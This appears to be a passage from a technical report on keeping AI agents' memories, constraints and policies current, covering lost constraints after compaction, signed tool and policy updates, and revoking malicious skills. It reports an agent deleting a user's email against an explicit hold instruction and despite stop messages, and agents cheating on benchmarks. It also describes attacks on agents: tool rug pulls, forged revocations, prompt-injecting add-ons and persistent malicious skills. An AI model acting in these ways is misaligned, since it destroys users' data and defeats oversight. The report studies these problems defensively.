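| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

The memory systems LightMem and CUPMem both use GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% by itself. LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 67.8% of the action questions, but most of its answers still failed. It rarely retired old memories. When new evidence arrived, the old evidence was among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

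CUPMem, built by the benchmark's developers, decides the status of old memories as soon as new evidence arrives. It also searches related areas, so when it learns of an injury, it checks travel habits too. This made it very good at recognising changes, but it acted on them less than half the time. A similar problem arises when someone edits a fact in a model's weights but the facts that follow from it stay unchanged.

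### Checking a draft against each change

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, check the agent's response before the user receives it. Earlier tools extract the claims in a draft and compare them with evidence, which works poorly when the draft depends on an outdated fact without stating it. GPT-5.5, used to check drafts this way, found the outdated premise in 88% of answers to recognition questions but only 38% of responses to action requests.

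Their tool, StateAuditor, therefore also starts from the facts that have changed. For each fact, a model checks whether the draft is consistent with the current value. Another step proposes a change from an old value to a new one and quotes the evidence for both. Ordinary code confirms that each quotation comes from a real memory entry and that the entry for the new value is later. If the draft relies on the old value, a model rewrites the draft.

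With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, the score on *STALE* was 39.5% with no check, 68.6% with an earlier version of the tool, and 73.6% with the proposed changes added. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls scored 69.2%, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain from 68.6% to 73.6%. Most of that gain came from action requests and false premises. On action requests involving knock-on changes, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 75.5%, but recognition of those changes fell from 67.5% to 63.0%.

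This approach can find "deploy at noon" even if nothing links it to the reviewer rule, because it checks whether the plan fits the new rule. It still needs a list of what has changed, and the code checks only where the evidence came from and when. In a deliberate test, it accepted all 290 pairs in which the newer statement was genuine but didn't replace the older one.

The full version of StateAuditor rewrote 80% of responses that had no conflict, mostly by adding a question to the user. A version that only made repairs rewrote 3% of them and scored 72.3%, and it would suit most users better. These results may not hold elsewhere, and on a harder set of 120 scenarios, StateAuditor did not improve accuracy.

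### What summaries leave out

Compaction can undo a correction that has already reached the agent. Zahn and Chana (2026) argue in *Facts as First Class Objects* that compression discards exceptions to general rules first. A summary could easily shorten "one reviewer may approve a deployment, but since ten o'clock live systems need two" to "one reviewer may approve a deployment", which omits the correction.

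Later summaries can't recover what an earlier one left out. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains that the agent writes each new summary from the previous one and the work done since, and treats whatever the summary contains as established. If a correction has an 80% chance of being kept at each compaction, it has about a one in three chance of still being there after five.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses on long programming tasks. The opening instructions set three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. All three were still in force, and the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

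On average, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The missing rules didn't explain why agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints. Summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a product requirement from its own files, but an instruction about how to work, such as "Get two approvals before deploying", may have no other copy if someone gave it only in conversation.

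### The deleted email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported losing email to an agent called OpenClaw. According to Yue's posts, quoted in Willison (2026), Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reported in the Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same routine had worked for weeks in a test inbox. The agent began deleting messages when Yue used it on the real inbox.

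According to Willison, Yue's screenshots show the agent's deletion commands and Yue's attempts to stop it, from "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m. to "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Yue finally ran to the computer and, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, ended the agent's processes.

The cause is less certain. Yue believed that the large inbox had triggered compaction, which lost the original instruction. But Yue had also been removing instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and wrote that one might have remained, adding "that's the part I haven't figured out yet". TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* suggested that the agent had gone back to its instructions for the test inbox, but said TechCrunch couldn't independently verify what happened. A lost instruction also doesn't explain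 why the agent ignored messages sent after the deletions began.

An experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, a small open model, a similar inbox and instruction. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a message to continue, it deleted email without permission in 30 of them. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 in which the instruction survived (8%).

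Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one reported session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. A repeated restriction then conflicts with the wrong goal given in the summary.

To fix this, the researchers keep constraints outside the summary. A small model reads each user message and copies any constraint into a register, which the harness adds to the context after every compaction. This preserved over 90% of constraints, compared with an average of 17% in ordinary summaries. When the agent had to choose between an action that followed the constraint and one that broke it, it chose correctly in 93% to 96% of tests, up from about 54%. To handle revocations, the register would also have to replace outdated entries, or it would preserve the one-reviewer rule as reliably as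 the two-reviewer rule.

### Actions that can't be recomputed

Rebuilding works only for things the company still controls. Once an agent has acted on the outside world, the company may have to compensate for the effect with a further action:

| What the agent produced | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| A summary, index or stored conclusion | Rebuild it from current sources |
| A planned deployment | Cancel it, or wait for a second approval |
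| A task given to a subagent | Stop it, reissue the instructions, and check what it has already done |
| An unauthorised deployment | Restore the earlier code, then deal with any effects on users |
| Deleted email | Restore it from the trash or a backup, if a copy exists |
| A message to a customer | Send a correction |
| A password sent to an outsider | Change the password |

A correction can't undo a message that a customer has already read. If the agent promised the new release for noon, the customer may already have told others, and the company can only explain the delay or offer something to make up for it. Either step also needs approval under the current rules. An agent that automatically emailed every affected customer could make a small mistake much worse.

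Only actions the agent took under the old rule after ten o'clock need such treatment, so the company has to know when it took each action and which version of the rule it relied on.

An agent that restarts from current sources will have the right rule, but it will have no record of the message it sent at half past ten. The harness needs to keep a log of outside actions that survives the restart. A company that rebuilds all its agents' notes and plans still needs dependency tracking for these actions, because a fresh plan doesn't show which customers need a correction.

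## How can an agent tell a genuine revocation from a forged one?

An agent that readily accepts corrections will also accept false ones. Suppose someone messages it that the company has gone back to requiring only one reviewer for code changes. The sender might be the head of engineering, or an attacker who wants to release malicious code with a single approval.

The harness could pin each instruction, keeping the exact approved text and ignoring later versions. Pinning blocks malicious changes but also genuine fixes, so an agent pinned to version 7 of the approval policy would never receive version 8. Automatic refresh lets in both kinds of change. ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons to the OpenClaw agent, warns in an audit of a tool for managing those add-ons that an unreviewed bulk update could change how the agent behaves in later sessions. To accept only genuine changes, the harness has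 to check who made each one, whether it is the latest, and whether that person had authority over the rule.

### Tools that change after approval

In a "rug pull", a supplier offers a harmless tool, then changes it after the user has approved it. Someone who breaks into the supplier's server can make the same kind of change. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool that later starts searching the user's documents for financial records and uploading them. The tool keeps its name and version number, so the client never asks for approval again. MCP does not require suppliers to sign tool descriptions or clients to pin them (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *MCPThreatHive*).

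Under Bhatt and colleagues' proposal, the supplier signs each tool definition with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the supplier signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The definition includes the description, the inputs, the permissions and a version number. The client also stores a hash of the definition the user approved, which is a short code that changes if the text changes. It then handles each definition it receives as follows:

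| What the client receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| An invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
| The approved version, unchanged | Accepts it |
| The same version number with different content | Logs possible tampering and asks the user again |
| A newer version | Asks the user to approve it |
| An older version | Allows it, warns or blocks it, depending on policy |

For revocation, the client should block older versions. Otherwise an attacker could bring back a withdrawn definition that still has a valid signature.

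Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that suppliers would have to manage keys, that the scheme needs wide adoption, and that frequent approval requests could annoy users. A user who clicks "approve" without reading gets little protection. Another limitation is that the signature covers the tool's definition but not the program running on the supplier's server. The definition can include a hash of the tool's interface, so changing the interface forces a new version. But the wallpaper tool could start reading documents without changing its interface.

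### Changes that version numbers miss

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a tool's behaviour changes while its recorded version stays the same. The researchers sent identical requests to 59 tools on 16 public servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools' answers changed by more than their normal variation. Three were weather tools with new data, and one recommended different documentation pages. The other three changed after being reinstalled at the same version numbers, because they relied on an unpinned library whose error messages had changed form. The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of the seven.

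ProbeID checks behaviour directly. When a company approves a tool, the software records its answers to as many as 512 test calls. It later repeats some or all of them and refuses the tool if the answers differ too much. If a replacement tool gives wrong answers to a share *φ* of inputs, the chance that *m* random tests include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *φ*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

With *φ* at 5%, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 32 tests is about 81%. ProbeID may still accept a tool that gives one wrong answer, because it has to allow for chance variation. When the researchers altered about one answer in twenty, ProbeID still accepted 14 of 22 tools after all 512 tests.

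They also tried ProbeID with an agent on 16 tasks, after secretly replacing the calculation and unit-conversion tools with faulty ones:

| | No check | ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned a wrong value | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks affected by a wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |
| Task success score | 100% | 100% |

Neither the checks nor the wrong values lowered the success score, so the score is a poor measure of the burden of checking or the harm from wrong values. Each check took about 500 test calls, which take under a second for a typical local tool, but a check of a slow weather tool took about four minutes with only 96 calls. A simpler comparison, which counted any difference in an answer as a full mismatch, did about as well in one run with 32 tests per check.

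The remaining errors came from two tools whose tests never triggered the faulty behaviour. One calculates a property of a stored table of numbers, but its tests referred to tables that didn't exist, so the genuine and faulty versions returned the same error.

ProbeID can detect a change but can't determine whether it is legitimate. In another test, it refused all 16 tools whose error messages the researchers had only reworded. Someone then has to approve the new behaviour and record new answers, which brings back the problem with pinning.

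### How The Update Framework protects software updates

Computers that install software updates face the same conflict. They have to accept new programs from the publisher and reject everyone else's, even if an attacker controls the network or the download server. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification that grew out of work begun in 2009, splits the job among four signing roles. A company could use them for its policies like this:

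| Role | What it signs | Who might hold the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys each role may use | Five directors, any three of whom must sign |
| Targets | The list of approved files and their hashes | Three managers, any two of whom must sign |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every such list | A policy administrator |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot | An automatic service |

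Every signed file has a version number, which protects against rollback attacks, and an expiry date, which protects against freeze attacks. In a rollback attack, someone sends the agent an old policy with a genuine signature. The harness has already accepted list version 8, so it refuses version 7. In a freeze attack, someone hides version 8 and keeps sending the agent the last files from before the change. If timestamps expire after ten minutes, the harness detects within ten minutes that something is wrong. This helps only if the harness then stops deployments, as with blocked status checks in browsers. Under TUF, the application decides whether to do so.

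Requiring several signatures protects against a stolen key. If each of three managers has a 1% chance of losing a key to a thief in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,400. The thefts wouldn't be independent if all three managers kept their keys on the same server.

A thief with enough keys could also sign version 1,000,000, so that the genuine version 9 looks like a rollback. To recover, the root role replaces the timestamp and snapshot keys. Each client then deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files and accepts the lower version numbers.

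### A signed change to the reviewer rule

With this system in place, the change to two reviewers would go like this:

1. The head of engineering writes the new policy. Two managers sign version 8 of the targets list, which contains the new policy's hash and no longer contains the old one's.
2. The policy administrator signs a snapshot that gives 8 as the current version of the list.
3. The automatic service signs a timestamp for that snapshot, valid for ten minutes, and keeps issuing new ones.
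4. Each agent's harness first checks for new root files, then fetches the timestamp, the snapshot, the list and the policy, in that order. It checks each file's signatures, version and expiry date, or its hash, before using it.
5. The harness removes the old policy from the context and inserts the new one.

Suppose an agent's laptop has been off for three weeks, and the company has replaced some keys in the meantime. The laptop has root file 4, and the current one is 6. The harness can't verify file 6 immediately, because the keys that signed it may not be listed in file 4. It first fetches file 5 and checks that it has enough signatures from the keys listed in file 4 and enough from those listed in file 5. It then checks file 6 against file 5 in the same way. Only file 6 has to be unexpired. Once the harness has the current keys, it can go straight to the latest policy, even if it missed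 several versions.

Until that process finishes, the laptop has only an expired timestamp, so its harness should block deployments. The first root file has to reach the laptop by another trusted route, such as the company's standard installation, because TUF doesn't secure its delivery.

### Who has authority over the rule

A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a particular text. The signatures behind the one-reviewer rule will still be mathematically valid in ten years, so the harness needs version numbers and expiry dates to check whether the rule is current. It also needs a record of who may decide what. If the supplier of the deployment tool signs a statement that one reviewer is enough, the signature is genuine, but the supplier has no authority over the company's approval policy.

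In TUF, the targets role can delegate trust to a supplier's keys for certain files only, such as those in a folder for the deployment tool. The harness would then ignore that supplier's statements about approval policy, even if they were validly signed. To end the delegation, the targets role signs a new list without it.

Disagreements are harder to settle when both parties have a claim to authority. TUF ranks the parties in a fixed order, so the first one listed for a file overrides the second. If the company lists the security team before the engineering team, the security team's approval rule applies even if the engineering team's is newer. Every agent gets the same answer, but someone has to choose the order in advance. Bhatt and colleagues' scheme doesn't settle such disputes, because it generally assumes that the user and the application are trustworthy. The instruction hierarchy ranks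 developers above users, but it doesn't establish whether a message really came from either.

A reasonable starting point is to let each party withdraw only what it granted:

| Party | Can withdraw | Can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| The company running the agent | Its own policies and permissions | Restore access to a user's private files after the user has withdrawn it |
| The user | Their request, or access to their files | Waive the second reviewer |
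| The tool's supplier | The tool, or an old description of it | Change the company's approval rule |
| Another agent | A task it delegated | Lift a limit placed on it |

If an action needs permission from several parties, any one of them can stop it, but none can restart it alone. Another agent could still pass on the company's signed policy, and the harness would check the company's signature without having to trust that agent. The drawback is that any party, such as a supplier, could disable the deployment tool in the middle of an emergency.

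### Should lifting a restriction need more proof?

A forged restriction usually causes a delay, while a forged permission can put malicious code into production. That is a good reason to require more proof for lifting a restriction than for adding one. TUF doesn't make this distinction because it doesn't interpret the files it protects.

A company could define the difference by comparing the actions that each version permits. If *A*<sub>old</sub> and *A*<sub>new</sub> are the sets of permitted actions, a change only tightens the rule when

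*A*<sub>new</sub> ⊆ *A*<sub>old</sub>.

Increasing the requirement from one reviewer to two meets this condition, since every release with two approvals also has one, but changing it back does not. Nor does a change to "two reviewers, but no security scan", because it permits releases that nobody has scanned. The company might require one manager's signature for changes that meet the condition and two for all others. This arrangement works for rules that software can evaluate, but not for instructions such as "word the release notes cautiously".

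False restrictions can also do serious damage, for example by blocking an urgent security repair. Biyani and colleagues found that some models readily obey fake stop requests, so an attacker may find it easy to halt an agent that doesn't check signatures. A company could limit the damage by having a restriction with only one signature lapse after a day unless a second manager confirms it. When a restriction lapses, the previous rule should return.

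### Keys, central control and unsigned text

Signing requires the company to store keys safely, replace them when managers leave, and keep enough signers available for emergencies. If two of the three managers lose their keys, nobody can correct a policy until the directors appoint new signers. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls regular re-signing by far the most controversial part of TUF because it addresses "a pretty narrow threat model". Re-signing is more broadly useful for agents because an expired timestamp also reveals an accidental loss of contact.

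Another concern is that whoever controls enough root keys can change the rules for every agent at once, and an honest mistake would spread just as fast. According to TUF, if attackers steal enough root keys, it is safest to assume they have already taken over the affected machines.

The most serious objection for agents is that signatures protect only the text that passes through the signed channel, so a prompt injection in an email or web page can still reach the model. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found a related problem in a ClawHub add-on called money-radar. Each time an agent used it, the add-on had the agent fetch a list of financial products from the publisher's website and recommend them through links that earned the publisher commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without changing the add-on, so a signature on the add-on would have remained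 valid.

The harness can reduce this risk by fetching rules only through the signed channel, and the deployment service should enforce the same signed policy.

### Withdrawing add-ons that agents have already installed

Withdrawal from public registries is still incomplete. The official MCP Registry lists tool servers for other marketplaces to copy. According to Model Context Protocol's *moderation policy*, removing a server normally means setting its status to "deleted" while leaving its description readable. The registry doesn't remove servers merely because they have security vulnerabilities. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* suggests that marketplaces fetch updates about once an hour and recommends keeping each server's status current. Marketplaces can choose whether to drop a deleted server, and the guidance doesn't cover copies that users have already installed. A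 code change from February 2026, described in a copy of the project on GitCode, lets publishers mark their own servers as deleted and point users to an alternative.

Many agents also install skills, which are folders of written instructions and sometimes programs. ClawHub can mark a skill as quarantined or revoked, which OpenClaw says makes it less available to people installing skills. When Unit 42 reported five malicious skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the publishers' accounts.

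Even new users aren't always fully protected. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found that 8 of the 76 skills it had confirmed as malicious were still available on ClawHub when it was published. After ClawHub removed another malicious skill, Snyk, a security company, found a variant under a nearly identical name that already had nearly 100 installations. A revocation list based on names would miss such a copy, and one based on hashes would miss it if the attacker had changed a single character.

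Existing installations are a much larger problem. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) describes a malicious campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026 before anyone disrupted it. Removal from the marketplace didn't affect the installed copies, because the skill format provides no way to send them a revocation.

Deleting the skill from the user's machine may not be enough either. Unit 42 describes skills that set up scheduled jobs, which kept contacting the attacker after the user removed the skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a skill that made every later session fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never invoked the skill again.

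An agent might also rebuild a revoked skill from traces left in places such as old transcripts, memory and tool descriptions. Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVION*, tested 88 cases where such traces remained. Without a defence, the agent restored the skill in every case. Their system deletes the traces it can find, then monitors for attempts to save or run anything derived from the rest. With this defence, the agent restored the skill in only 10 cases (11.4%), and the system blocked none of the harmless tasks in the test. The researchers designed each case to include a way to recover the skill, so the results don't show how often agents would rebuild one in ordinary use.

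A harness could do much of the clean-up if it kept a record of what each skill installed. At the start of every session, it would check its skills against a signed list of withdrawn versions. If it found a match, it would disable the skill, stop any jobs the skill had created, and tell the user which passwords and keys to replace. This check would have to run outside the agent's control, since a malicious skill could otherwise tell the agent to skip it.
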